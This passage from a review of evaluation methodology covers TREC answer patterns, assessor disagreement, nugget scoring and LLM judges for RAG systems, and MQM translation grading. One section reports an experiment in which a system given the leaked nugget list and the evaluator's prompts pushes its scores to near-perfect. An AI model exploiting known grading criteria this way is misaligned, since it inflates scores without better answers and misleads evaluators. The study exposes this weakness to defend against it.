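Voorhees and Tice tried to solve this problem with answer patterns. Each pattern is a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings, and a program accepts any answer that contains a match. For a question about which American river is nicknamed Big Muddy, the pattern might be "Mississippi", which would match both "the Mississippi" and "Mississippi is the longest river in the US". The 198 questions needed 338 patterns, fewer than two each on average.

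The ranking of the runs by patterns had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking by the adjudicated labels, about as high as the figure for a single human assessor. But the patterns came from answers that assessors had already accepted in these same runs. The high tau therefore shows that 338 patterns can summarise old judgments, but it is weak evidence that they can replace an assessor for new answers.

Two runs with formatting errors, submitted by a team from the University of Ottawa and Canada's National Research Council, provided a small test of pattern matching. The assessors had not judged these runs, so the runs' answers had not shaped the patterns. Voorhees and Tice compared the scores from human judging with those from pattern matching. The two scores were practically equal for one run, at 0.291 and 0.292, but were 0.432 and 0.467 for the other. If 41 runs were spread evenly between 0 and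 0.65, a difference of 0.035 would equal about two places in the ranking.

The two runs show that the error for a new run can be negligible or substantial, and that its developers can't tell which without the human judging that the patterns were meant to replace. Two runs from one team are too few to establish how large such errors usually are.

Breck and colleagues built a more flexible program, which reduced words to their stems and counted how many words of a reference answer appeared in a system's answer. It agreed with the assessors on 93% to 95% of answers, but 85% of the answers were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed on 85%. The published counts for one setting give an overlap of 0.68 between the program's labels and the assessors'. The program's ranking of the 41 runs had a tau of 0.920 with the official one.

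Some of its mistakes came from answers that contained the right word in the wrong role. One question asked who had fired a woman from her position with the San Diego council. The answer was Bruce Henderson, but one system returned a passage mentioning "Jim Sills, Henderson's top assistant". The assessor rejected the passage, but a search for "Henderson" finds a match in it.

Breck and colleagues also warned that the program "cannot adapt to novel responses", because its reference answers came partly from strings that the assessors had accepted. They expected more trouble with questions that ask for a reason. When the question was why the cult leader David Koresh wanted a typewriter, one system's answer mentioned recording his revelations and another's mentioned writing them. A later system might use "transcribe" or "chronicle", and somebody would have to add each word to the reference answers.

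### Exact answers in 2002

Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), tested whether system rankings were still stable after TREC changed the task in 2002. Each system gave one answer to each of 500 questions, and the answer had to be exact, with nothing added. Assessors labelled each answer right, wrong, inexact or unsupported. An unsupported answer was correct, but the document cited with it did not support it.

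Three assessors judged each of the 15,948 answers and disagreed about 1,886 (12%). But most answers were plainly wrong. Of the 3,725 that at least one assessor did not judge wrong, half were in dispute. Across all questions combined, the overlap on "right" answers was at most 0.58. About a third of the disputes were between right and inexact. For a question about Tom Cruise's wife, some assessors accepted "Kidman" and others wanted "Nicole Kidman".

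The official score also took confidence into account. Each system ordered its 500 answers from most to least certain, and its score was

(1/500) × the sum, over positions i from 1 to 500, of (correct answers among the first i)/i.

The answer in first place counts in every term of the sum. If it is correct, it adds 0.0136 to the score, nearly seven times the 0.002 it would add to the proportion of correct answers. One disputed label near the top can therefore have a large effect on the score. The mean tau between rankings was 0.930 with this score and 0.945 with the proportion of correct answers. In 2001, when systems could still return five answers, the mean tau was 0.967.

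Voorhees considered both values acceptable, and her best argument is that nearly all the runs that changed places had similar scores. Comparing the three single-assessor rankings with the adjudicated one, she found 177 swaps under the confidence-weighted score. Only four involved runs at least 0.05 apart, and none involved runs 0.07 or more apart.

She then estimated how often another set of 500 questions would reverse a comparison. A difference of 0.05 would reverse about 8% of the time, and the rate fell below 5% only at a difference of 0.07. The assessors therefore reversed only differences that were already too small to trust. By this standard, three of the ten leading groups' runs counted as equal, and so did another five.

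Voorhees wrote that neither the earlier task nor the 2002 one had produced a reusable collection. The assessors' labels ranked the participating systems well, but nobody could use them to score later systems.

### Scoring a system that arrived later

Researchers still scored answers using the patterns and lists of supporting documents that NIST released each year. Lin measured how poorly this worked. A strict score required an answer to match a pattern and come from a listed document, while a lenient score required only the pattern match.

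Neither the strict nor the lenient score reproduced the official results well, even for the runs that had supplied the patterns. For TREC 2002, the tau with the official ranking was 0.817 for the strict score and 0.820 for the lenient one, well below the 0.96 from TREC-8. The new requirements probably explain much of the drop, because matching a pattern doesn't test whether a document supports an answer. For example, one document described Joe Louis as the first African-American heavyweight since Jack Johnson to get close to the title. A system that took "Jack Johnson" from it correctly named the first black champion, but the document doesn't establish that he was the first.

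The strict score was much worse for new systems. Somebody answered the first 100 questions by hand, searching the documents for each answer, and this run scored 0.53 when it should have scored close to 1.

Lin also tried leaving out teams' contributions, as Zobel had done for document search. The best run of TREC 2003 had a strict score of 0.649. When Lin removed the documents that only that run's team had contributed, the score fell to 0.446 and the run dropped from first place to seventh. The best runs generally lost the most because they answered hard questions for which few other systems had found a supporting document, so this kind of evaluation is least reliable for the best systems.

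A comparison between two new systems can also be unfair, because the method does not always penalize both equally. Lin tested this by leaving out two teams' runs at a time. On TREC 2002, 230 of 2,211 pairs changed order, and 48 of those had official scores more than 0.05 apart. The largest difference reversed was 0.254.

These losses come more from missing documents than from unfamiliar strings. Each run gave one answer per question, so the pool was only one document deep, and the lists held about four documents per question. Deeper pools would find more of the missing documents but wouldn't help recognise a correct answer in new words.

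A team from the University of Maryland and MIT later built a reusable collection by working backwards from known answers. To find articles naming the volcano that destroyed Pompeii, the team searched for "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius" together and read the results. For 110 of the TREC 2002 questions, it read 6,009 documents and found 1,901 that supported an answer, or about 17 per question, compared with 3.7 in NIST's lists. The work took about 230 hours, or two hours per question. The tau between rankings of the 2002 runs by the new labels and by NIST's was 0.87.

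The method can find too many articles or miss relevant ones. The team gave up on the question of which country Berlin is in because far too many articles mention both Berlin and Germany. Lin describes an article from January 1994 that a search for "Lenin" and "1924" would miss. It mentions the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death that Friday, which is enough to work out the date he died.

More importantly, the team made its labels reusable by attaching them to documents again. The collection tests whether a system found an article that supports the answer, while the patterns check the answer's wording. A language model that answers from memory cites no article, so its answer can't be looked up in these labels.

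### Model outputs in a single round

Suppose a company sends the same prompts to several models, and each grader reads all the models' answers to a given prompt. Every answer then has a label, so no judgments are missing. The TREC-8 question-answering trial used the same design, so we have good reason to expect a similarly stable ranking, as long as the models differ enough in quality and the graders don't share a preference for one model's style.

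Some direct evidence comes from *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025). In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model searches for documents and writes its answer from them. Crowd workers made 47,320 comparisons between pairs of answers on 65 TREC topics, judging seven qualities such as coverage and coherence. Gienapp and colleagues found the results reliable, and more cost-effective than having people or language models score answers one at a time. The method still takes considerable work, at about 100 comparisons per topic for each quality, and models released later would need new comparisons.

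TREC now evaluates long answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with 105 questions of several sentences each, more than 150 submissions and answers of up to 400 words. Each sentence of an answer cites passages from a fixed collection. The passages have identifiers, so their relevance labels can be reused for later systems. Whether a cited passage supports the sentence is also checked, but that label applies only to that sentence and passage together. If a new system cites the same passage in a new sentence, a new check is needed.

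### A model that arrives later

A model released a year later has no labels, so someone has to grade its answers. Often the original graders have left, or the instructions have changed. The new and old scores then come from separate panels, so differences in how strictly the panels grade become part of the score gap between the models.

Suppose last year's assessor accepted "1789" for the Bastille question and this year's requires the full date. A new model that answers "1789" gets no credit, though an earlier model got full marks for the same answer. If 20 of 198 questions depend on such a rule and the new assessors are stricter on all of them, a model that repeats the old answers word for word scores about ten percentage points lower.

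None of the TREC tau values between assessors measures the risk that rankings will change when separate panels judge different systems. Whenever NIST replaced an assessor, it applied the new labels for that question to all the runs. A test of separate panels would have to score some runs with one assessor's labels and the rest with another's, then check whether the order stayed the same. The three sets of TREC-8 labels would allow such a test, but the published correlations come from the crossed design, which scores every run with the same labels.

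The remedy is still for the new panel to regrade the old answers, ideally mixed with the new ones and without knowing which model wrote which. This doubles the work of comparing one new model with one old model, and comparing more models takes more work. Users of a search collection mostly avoid this extra work.

### Answers that change from one sample to the next

Most search systems return the same list for a repeated query, but a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Human labels therefore describe a sample of a model's answers. Anyone who deletes those answers and runs the same model again has to grade the new ones from scratch.

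Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i, and graders see one answer to each of n questions. Sampling alone then gives the model's score a variance of

(1/n²) × the sum, over all questions, of p_i(1 − p_i).

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the variation in its score between rounds. If half of 198 questions are of that kind and the model gets each of the others right half the time, its score has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The difference between two rounds' scores would then have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, even with the same model and perfectly consistent graders.

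In the earlier variance model, this effect is part of the residual, so more prompts or more answers per prompt will reduce it. But re-judging stored answers can't detect it, because both sets of graders read the same sample. The ranking could therefore change if the models answered again, even when tau between graders is high.

### No complete list of good answers

Average precision uses R, the number of known relevant documents. R is often too low, but the true number is definite, because the collection is finite and a reader could in principle count every relevant document in it.

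Most prompts have no such number. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of correct answers, and notes that the whole set is hard to list because so many paraphrases can express the same point. For a request such as "write a letter to my landlord", even which responses belong in the set is a matter of opinion.

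Graders can judge whether an answer is good, or better than another, but not what share of all the good answers a model has found. Average precision and recall therefore have no direct equivalent here. This removes one source of bias, because errors in estimating R can't affect a measure that doesn't use it. But it also leaves the evaluation without a natural upper limit. The best answer graders have seen may be far from the best possible, and a later model's answers may show that earlier top marks were too generous.

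### Whether fixed prompts can replace a fixed pool

Someone might argue that a model benchmark's scores are comparable from year to year because every model answers the same prompts.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison fairer, because unusually hard prompts are hard for both. But someone still has to read and label each new answer, and reusing prompts doesn't remove differences between graders.

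The reply works much better when each prompt comes with a reference answer, because the reference is the same for every model. Recent language models are very good at checking short answers against a reference. On hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with the correct grading by Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. DeepSeek v3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports a test on 400 short answers in which a model's grading had a kappa of 0.97 with one human annotator and 0.93 with the other. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.95 with each other.

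Lin's complaint that no algorithm could recognise a harmless change of wording is therefore largely out of date for short factual answers. The method still needs questions specific enough to have only one answer, though that answer may be worded in several ways, and Chandak and colleagues selected questions that met this condition.

A harder test is whether an old answer key remains fair when a new kind of system appears. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) scored 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from a popular benchmark, first by exact match with the key and then by human judgment. Ten of the systems searched for passages and gave short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, which answered from memory and often in full sentences.

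| System | Exact match | Human judging |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% (12th) | 71.4% (joint 4th) |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% (11th) | 75.8% (1st) |
| DPR | 45.9% (10th) | 58.8% (12th) |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% (joint 4th) | 73.1% (joint 2nd) |
| EMDR² | 53.2% (1st) | 73.1% (joint 2nd) |

The prompts and the key were the same for all 12 systems, but the key ranked the best system second from last. The tau between the two rankings was only 0.23, though it rises to about 0.65 without the two language models. The key was tolerable for the kind of system its writers had in mind but badly unfair to the language models, and old document pools can fail in the same way.

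Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the experiment on 444 of the TREC 2002 questions, whose answers are checked against patterns instead of fixed strings. This time, pattern matching and human judging gave almost the same ranking of the seven newer systems, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT. But pattern matching still put the best TREC run of 2002, at 88.1%, ahead of every newer system. With human judging, both versions of InstructGPT beat it, by 1.9 and 2.9 percentage points.

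That reversal is uncertain because the annotators judged the newer systems' answers, but Kamalloo and colleagues don't describe any new judging of the 2002 run. Human judging raised the newer systems' scores by an average of 9.9 points. Even on the same questions, then, a lead of two or three points over a run that didn't get the same treatment is poor evidence of which was better. The 2002 run would probably have gained less, since its own answers had helped to shape the patterns, but nobody can say how much less without judging it.

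How much a fixed answer key distorts a ranking also depends on the questions. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) ranks five systems by string matching and by human judging on two sets of questions. The two methods give the same order on one set, but on the other they order three of the ten pairs of systems differently, including the top two.

For longer answers, Arabzadeh, Bigdeli and Clarke tried to reuse TREC's old relevance labels in *Adapting Standard Retrieval Benchmarks to Evaluate Generated Answers* (2024). They turned each generated answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the vector of a passage known to be relevant. They tested the method on several models, including some told to write plausible but wrong answers, and concluded that the old benchmarks could be used to evaluate generated answers. But similarity measures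 quality only indirectly, so a good answer that resembles none of the known passages will score too low, just as an unjudged relevant document does.

A language model can also grade long answers without a reference. If the model and its instructions stay the same, this year's answers and last year's have the same grader, which is rarely true with a human panel. This would restore the crossed design, though the model's own biases would remain.

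## Nugget scoring: reusable criteria in place of reusable judgments

Assessors can list the facts that a good answer should contain before anyone has written the answer, though they can't label the answer itself in advance. In 2003 TREC began to evaluate some answers this way, with an assessor listing the facts once and then checking every answer against the list. TREC calls each fact a nugget, and it must be specific enough for the assessor to decide whether an answer contains it. Unlike answer patterns, nuggets are matched by meaning, so an answer can contain a nugget without sharing any of its words. The rubrics that physicians write for grading medical answers follow the same principle.

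### Definition questions and pyramids

Nugget scoring was designed for definition questions, such as "What is a golden parachute?" According to NIST, the main question-answering task of 2003 had three types of question: definition questions, questions with a short factual answer, and questions that asked for a list. Two good definitions may share almost no wording. In a pilot, assessors differed when they scored whole answers but still broadly agreed on which systems were best and worst. For each question, an assessor then made a list of nuggets from the question author's definition and all the systems' answers.

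The assessor also marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that an answer without them can't be good. The rest were "okay", worth including but not essential. Recall was the share of vital nuggets that an answer contained. Precision was harder, because nobody can count all the facts in a piece of prose, so TREC used length instead. Each nugget in the answer, vital or okay, earned an allowance of 100 characters. Precision was 1 for an answer within its allowance, and otherwise

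precision = 1 − (length − allowance)/length.

The score combined precision P and recall R as 26PR/(25P + R), which gives recall far more weight. For example, a 400-character answer with two of the four vital nuggets and one okay nugget has an allowance of 300 characters. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.51.

Okay nuggets only increase the length allowance, so the score depends mostly on which nuggets one assessor considers vital. In 2006 Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman identified this as a source of instability. Some questions had very few vital nuggets, and on many questions the median score across runs was zero. An assessor with a slightly different idea of what was vital could have turned many of those zeros into respectable scores.

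Lin and Demner-Fushman took their remedy from research on summaries, where the "pyramid" method gives a fact more weight if more human-written summaries include it. They asked several assessors to vote on whether each nugget was vital. A nugget's weight is its number of votes divided by the highest number that any nugget received.

| Nugget | Votes out of 5 | Weight | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
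| A | 5 | 1.0 | No |
| B | 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |

In this invented example, the answer scores 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. With a single assessor, it would score 0 if the assessor considered only A vital, 0.5 if A and B, and 0.67 if all three. TREC adopted the pyramid in 2006, and Hoa Trang Dang and Lin found that it made the evaluation more stable for little extra work. The votes average out differences of opinion about importance, but all the voters use the same list of facts, and usually one person still decides which facts each answer contains.

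### Scoring one answer

TREC returned to nuggets in 2024 for its first track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the main measure, strict vital recall, which is the share of the vital nuggets on the list that an answer fully supports. Partially supported nuggets don't count, and there is no penalty for length within the 400-word limit.

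One question was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". GPT-4o answered that the rulers captured people inland, took them to the coast and sold them to European traders for economic gain, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's expansion. A language model wrote the following nuggets and matched them to the answer.

| Nugget | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
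| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Full |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | None |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Full |
| The trade led to more slavery within Africa | Okay | Partial |

Two of the four vital nuggets have full support, so strict vital recall is 0.5. If partial support earned half a point, it would be 0.625.

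Pradeep and colleagues also show five nuggets for the same question from a list that a NIST assessor had edited. The answer contains the only vital one, that rulers sold slaves to European traders, so its strict vital recall on these five is 1. It lacks the other four, which are okay nuggets such as the sale of debtors and of criminals. Both sets are extracts from longer lists, so neither 0.5 nor 1 is the answer's real score, but the same answer can look mediocre or perfect depending on who made the list.

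### Three kinds of disagreement

People can disagree about which facts to put on the list, which of them are vital, and whether a given answer contains them. Evaluations often report one correlation that mixes all three kinds of disagreement.

*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the first kind. It describes a program that writes nuggets as questions with accepted answers. For a topic about the Murchison meteorite, the paper pairs ten nuggets written by human assessors with the closest ones from the program. Only two pairs required the same information. The other eight covered related matters, such as the meteorite's composition and the age of its materials, but a report could easily satisfy one list and not the other.

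People seem to be stricter than models about which nuggets are vital. In the 2024 track, NIST assessors marked about 60% of their nuggets as vital, while GPT-4o marked 66% to 70% of its own nuggets on the same topics.

Assessors and GPT-4o also differed in matching nuggets to answers. With the same edited nuggets and the same answers, assessors found full support in 35.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 27.2%. GPT-4o assigned "partial" much more often, a label that earns no credit under strict scoring. Pradeep and colleagues caution that another model or prompt might behave differently.

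In 2024 the assessor who made a topic's nugget list also matched it to the answers, and nobody repeated the work. This kept the interpretation of each nugget consistent, but the track has no counterpart to Voorhees's comparisons between assessors. Its correlations compare people with models, and it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model without knowing how well two people would agree.

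### The tracks of 2024 and 2025

In both years, people could judge only a fraction of the topics. The figures for 2025 come from Upadhyay and colleagues.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics judged by NIST assessors | 56 of 301 | 22 of 105 |
| Who judged the source documents | Assessors | Assessors |
| Who drafted the nuggets | GPT-4o for 36 topics, assessors for 20 | Several language models |
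| Who settled the final list | Assessors | Assessors |
| Who matched nuggets to answers | Assessors, for 45 runs | Assessors, for 20 runs |
| Run-level tau with fully automatic scoring | 0.887 (edited drafts), 0.727 (assessors' own nuggets) | About 0.80 |

The correlations are for strict vital recall, and the one for 2025 is calculated from the published scores. In the fully automatic version, models did every step, including the relevance judgments.

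The 45 runs in 2024 form 990 pairs, so a tau of 0.887 means that about 56 pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.727 means about 135. Part of the difference comes from the number of topics. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the 36 topics with edited drafts, the higher tau fell to 0.826. They suggest that the rest may be due to anchoring, since assessors who start from a model's draft are likely to end up with a similar list. The assessors edited carefully, spending about an hour per topic, compared with two and a half hours to write a list from scratch. But the drafts they edited came from the same model as the nuggets they were compared with, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The tau of 0.727 is probably the better guide to how far people and models agree, though it is based on only 20 topics.

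Agreement on single topics was much weaker. The average tau per topic was 0.490 for strict vital recall with edited drafts, and ranged from 0.360 to 0.539 across the two kinds of list and two scoring measures. A tau of 0.490 means about one in four pairs of runs changes order. Many of these errors average out over dozens of topics, as they do in document search, but a developer can't rely on the automatic score to show which questions a system answers badly. When people finalized the list and the model did only the matching, the average per topic rose from 0.490 to 0.662.

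The 2025 track had no nuggets that people had written from scratch. Tau was about 0.83 when a model did only the matching, slightly above the 0.80 for full automation. Agreement on individual topics was again highest when people had finalized the nuggets.

However, model matching was stricter than the assessors' in 2024 and more lenient in 2025. On the same nuggets, strict vital recall across the 20 runs in 2025 averaged about 0.25 with the assessors' matching and 0.34 with GPT-4.1's. Scores from different years' matchers therefore can't be compared, even if the nugget list stays the same.

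### Which step causes the trouble?

A second TREC track in 2025, RAGTIME, asked for reports based on news in four languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough human evaluation. NIST assessors wrote an average of 16 nuggets for each of 34 requests, without help from a model, and then checked 24,399 sentences from the submitted reports against them. A nugget counted only if the sentence's citations supported it.

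When a Llama model did the matching instead, with the same human-written nuggets, the two rankings by nugget coverage had a tau of only 0.549, meaning that more than one pair of runs in five changed order. A version of tau that discounts swaps between runs with similar scores was lower still, at 0.417, so the changes weren't limited to near-ties.

The scores also differed widely. The highest coverage of any run was about 23% of the nuggets according to the assessors and 50% according to the model. The model ranked one of the 47 multilingual runs fourth, with 48% coverage, while the assessors ranked it 37th, with 12%. Much of that gap probably comes from citations, which the assessors accepted for 27% of the run's sentences and the model accepted for 65%. The assessors' scores also depend partly on another model, which filled in about a third of the citation checks after an error left them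 undone.

Li and colleagues studied nugget writing and matching separately, using the same track and reports from a similar task, the 2024 NeuCLIR track. Both columns below give tau with a ranking based on nuggets that people wrote and matched.

| Nuggets written by | Matching done by | NeuCLIR 2024 | RAGTIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Model | 0.630 | 0.578 |
| DoGMaTiQ | Model | 0.586 | 0.505 |

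Most of the disagreement appears in the first row, where only the matching is automatic. Also replacing the human nuggets lowers tau by another 0.04 to 0.07. When the same model matched both nugget lists on RAGTIME, the rankings from human and DoGMaTiQ nuggets had a tau of 0.734, much higher than either ranking's correlation with the ranking from the assessors' own matching.

Automatic matching looks better in the RAG track than in RAGTIME. The RAG track used a stronger matching model than RAGTIME's Llama, and its nugget scores didn't depend on citations. Either difference could explain the result, so neither track shows how well models match nuggets in general.

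An automatic matcher isn't perfectly repeatable either. The 0.630 for NeuCLIR came from an attempt to reproduce an earlier experiment that had found 0.73. Li and colleagues discussed the gap with the original team and put it down to randomness in the model and stricter versions of the matching program.

### The first results from 2026

In 2026 the RAG track scored the same reports on the same 25 topics with two nugget lists, one written by people and one by a program. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict vital recall of the team's seven runs and of the track's median run. GPT-6.1 Sol did all the matching.

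| Run | Human-written nuggets | Automatic nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| brief-hybrid | 0.691 | 0.644 |
| brief-base | 0.691 | 0.648 |
| sol-research-first | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| sol-default | 0.679 | 0.630 |
| facets | 0.627 | 0.390 |
| owa-glm5 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| facetrag | 0.460 | 0.139 |
| Track median | 0.488 | 0.155 |

The median fell by two thirds with the automatic list, but the four best runs in the table lost only about 0.04 each. So a statement such as "this system covers half of the vital facts" means little without the list.

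The order hardly changed, with only the top three runs swapping places, and their scores differ by at most 0.007 in either column. A significance test found no difference among the top four on any of the official coverage measures. Tau between the two columns is 0.76, which would look worrying without the scores to show how close the top three runs were. But all seven runs came from one team, and the gaps below the leaders are wide, so these results don't establish that the order held across the whole track.

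The automatic list may have favoured long reports. The correlation between length and coverage within a topic averaged 0.72 with automatic nuggets and 0.42 on another batch of 17 topics with human-written criteria. The four leading runs averaged between 830 and 937 words, and the other three between 389 and 754. Zendel and colleagues warn that these runs also differed in models and methods, so length may not be the cause.

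Human readers didn't always prefer the report with more nuggets. In the batch of 17 topics, sol-research-first had higher coverage than owa-glm5 (0.892 to 0.853), but assessors favoured owa-glm5 on 13 topics in side-by-side comparisons. On a question about school safety, owa-glm5 covered only a quarter of the vital items, while sol-research-first covered three quarters, but owa-glm5 won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other reports. In the batch of 25 topics, assessors wrote nuggets before comparing reports, and sol-research-first came out ahead. That difference wasn't significant, and both the topics and the procedure had changed. Owa-glm5 was easier to read on all 17 topics of the first batch, which may have helped it, though a larger readability advantage didn't predict a stronger preference.

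### The case for letting models judge

The practical argument for automatic judging is strong. In 2024 NIST had the resources to judge two runs per group on 56 topics. A model scored every submitted run on all 301 topics, and could as easily score a system submitted a week later. Once the nugget list exists, a developer can test new versions of a system many times a day. Models also make it easy to regrade old answers alongside new ones, which is laborious for a human panel.

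Imperfect labels may be good enough for ranking, as they are with human assessors. In a separate task of the 2025 track, none of the participating programs gave more than 34% of documents the same label as NIST's assessors on a five-point scale, and the highest kappa was 0.21. Yet a group of models ranked the track's retrieval runs in much the same order as the assessors did.

### Soboroff's objection

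*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* opposes this use of models for reasons that a high correlation doesn't rebut. Soboroff's central argument is that an evaluation can't show that a system is better than the answer key. The evaluation counts the key as correct, so a system that reproduces the key gets the best possible score. A better system must differ from the key somewhere, and it loses points wherever it does.

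Suppose ten documents are relevant to a topic, and a model's answer key lists eight of them plus two that aren't relevant. A system that returns the key's ten documents scores 1.0 on precision at 10, while a perfect system, which returns the ten relevant documents, scores 0.8. If the key came from this year's best model, a better model next year may therefore score lower than this year's.

Soboroff had seen something similar in 2001, when he labelled random documents from TREC pools as relevant and rescored the runs. The best systems looked like the worst. Javed Aslam and Robert Savell later explained that systems score well under random labels when they retrieve what other systems also retrieve, but the best systems, like the worst, find documents that the others don't.

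Human keys have a ceiling too, as Parry and colleagues found on the 2019 collection. Soboroff accepts this, but he objects that a model's key makes the model the ideal instead of a person. The same model is also likely to be part of the systems under test, so the key and those systems may share mistakes.

He allows some exceptions. Models could check for assessors' mistakes or provide rough training labels. They could even produce the answer key if they had information about relevance that the tested systems lacked, such as human judgments on the same topics.

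The last exception seems to fit nugget matching rather well. A model that matches human-written nuggets has a list that the systems haven't seen, and it only has to check whether a text contains a stated fact. A model that also writes the list lacks this advantage. By Soboroff's reasoning, automatic matching should be much safer than automatic nugget writing, as long as the list stays secret.

Experiments have confirmed the danger of shared mistakes more directly than they have confirmed the ceiling. In 2025 Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz took systems from the 2024 RAG track and reordered their documents with a program that used a model to judge relevance. According to the summary in *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), human assessors found that the reordering improved the systems, but the same program, used as the judge, overrated them. Tau between its ranking and the human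 one fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten.

Li and colleagues ran into a similar problem by accident. Ten of the RAGTIME runs came from a system that used a Llama model to plan its reports around nuggets it had generated. When Li's program also used Llama to write its nuggets, it inflated the scores of those ten runs, and tau between its ranking and the ranking from human nuggets was only 0.319. With nuggets from Claude, a different model family, tau was 0.734. Claude's nuggets also fit each request better, so the shared use of Llama may not explain the whole difference.

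### When systems know the list

Dietz and colleagues tested what happens when the nugget list isn't secret. Their system, Crucible, generates its own nuggets for a request, finds sentences in the retrieved documents that answer them, and assembles those sentences into a report. The test used 19 report requests from NeuCLIR 2024, for which people had written the nuggets without help from a model. A Llama model did the matching.

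When Dietz and colleagues replaced Crucible's own nuggets with the evaluators' list, nugget recall rose by 44 to 59%. They then let Crucible discard any sentence that the evaluation program's own prompts would have rejected. With both advantages, its scores for recall, citation support and the other measures reached 0.97 to 0.99.

This test simulated a complete leak, and no system in it actually guessed the whole list. Partial leaks are much more plausible. Crucible sometimes came up with one of the evaluators' nuggets unaided, such as the amount a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Such overlap will probably be more common where a model drafts the nuggets and people only edit them, as in the 2025 RAG track.

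It isn't clear whether the reports also became better for a reader. Covering the facts an assessor wanted is an improvement in one sense. But when Dietz and colleagues compared two of Crucible's reports on the same request, one written normally and one with both advantages, they couldn't agree which had more relevant facts, and the scores don't reflect that doubt.

They recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit their systems to a platform that keeps the nuggets and prompts private. This would protect the scores but remove some of the convenience that made automatic nuggets attractive. Researchers can download TREC's old relevance judgments and run evaluations themselves. Those judgments are open to the same kind of abuse, but a published nugget list is easier to exploit because a system can write the listed facts into its answer, whereas a search system can only return existing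 documents.

### How much reusability returns

A nugget list restores part of what a document pool provides, because the decisions about which facts matter, and how much, stay the same for every system scored later. A demanding list is equally demanding for all systems, so the design is crossed for the first two kinds of disagreement, even if the systems are years apart.

A nugget list can be reused, but someone still has to read each new answer and decide whether it contains each nugget, and a different panel may be stricter about what counts as full support. The list reduces disagreement, because "does the answer mention that rulers sold slaves to European traders?" is a much more definite question than "is this a good answer?" But the RAG and RAGTIME results show that changing the matcher can raise or lower scores by a third or more. A fair comparison needs the same matcher for old and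 new answers, so evaluators should keep the old answers as well as the list.

The list can also be unfair to a new kind of system, because assessors draw nuggets from the documents or answers that earlier systems found. A correct fact missing from the list earns nothing, just like a relevant document missing from an old pool. If a list has ten vital nuggets, and a new system's answer contains six of them and three equally important facts that aren't on the list, it scores 0.6 and loses to an older system with seven of the ten.

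Evaluators can add the missing facts, but they then have to check every old answer for them. A model can do this quickly, but human assessors would have to reread all the old answers.

Nuggets work best for questions whose good answers share a core of facts, like the definition questions of 2003. They measure tone, organisation and sound judgment much less well, and strict vital recall doesn't penalise false sentences. A poem or a difficult letter may have no list of facts worth writing, in which case graders have to compare whole answers again.

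## Controlled studies that re-rate model outputs

Machine translation resembles the grading of language models more closely than document search does, because every system writes its own text. Translation researchers have often paid several people to grade the same outputs, so researchers can use their data to measure how much a ranking depends on the graders when few labels apply to more than one system. Most of the data come from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs a competition between systems, as TREC does for search.

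### Scoring by marking errors

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator compares a translation with its source text, highlights each error, and assigns it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A program then adds up the penalties for the errors.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets the penalty at 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A segment, usually a sentence or two, gets 25 points if it is too garbled to analyse. A system's score is its average penalty over all segments, so lower is better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart.

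Two graders can find the same errors in a translation and still give it very different scores. Suppose the translation has one wrong word and one clumsy phrase. A grader who considers the wrong word a major error gives the translation 6 points, and one who considers it minor gives it 2.

### Professionals and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators grade outputs from the 2020 WMT competition with MQM. Each language pair had six translators, and three of them graded each segment. Each pair also had ten sets of translations, including two or three by human translators. Crowd workers and six other professionals scored the same segments on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The table gives Kendall's tau between each ranking and the MQM ranking, calculated from the published ranks.

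| Ranking compared with MQM | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Other professionals, 0–6 scale | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Official WMT ranking | 0.29 | 0.00 |

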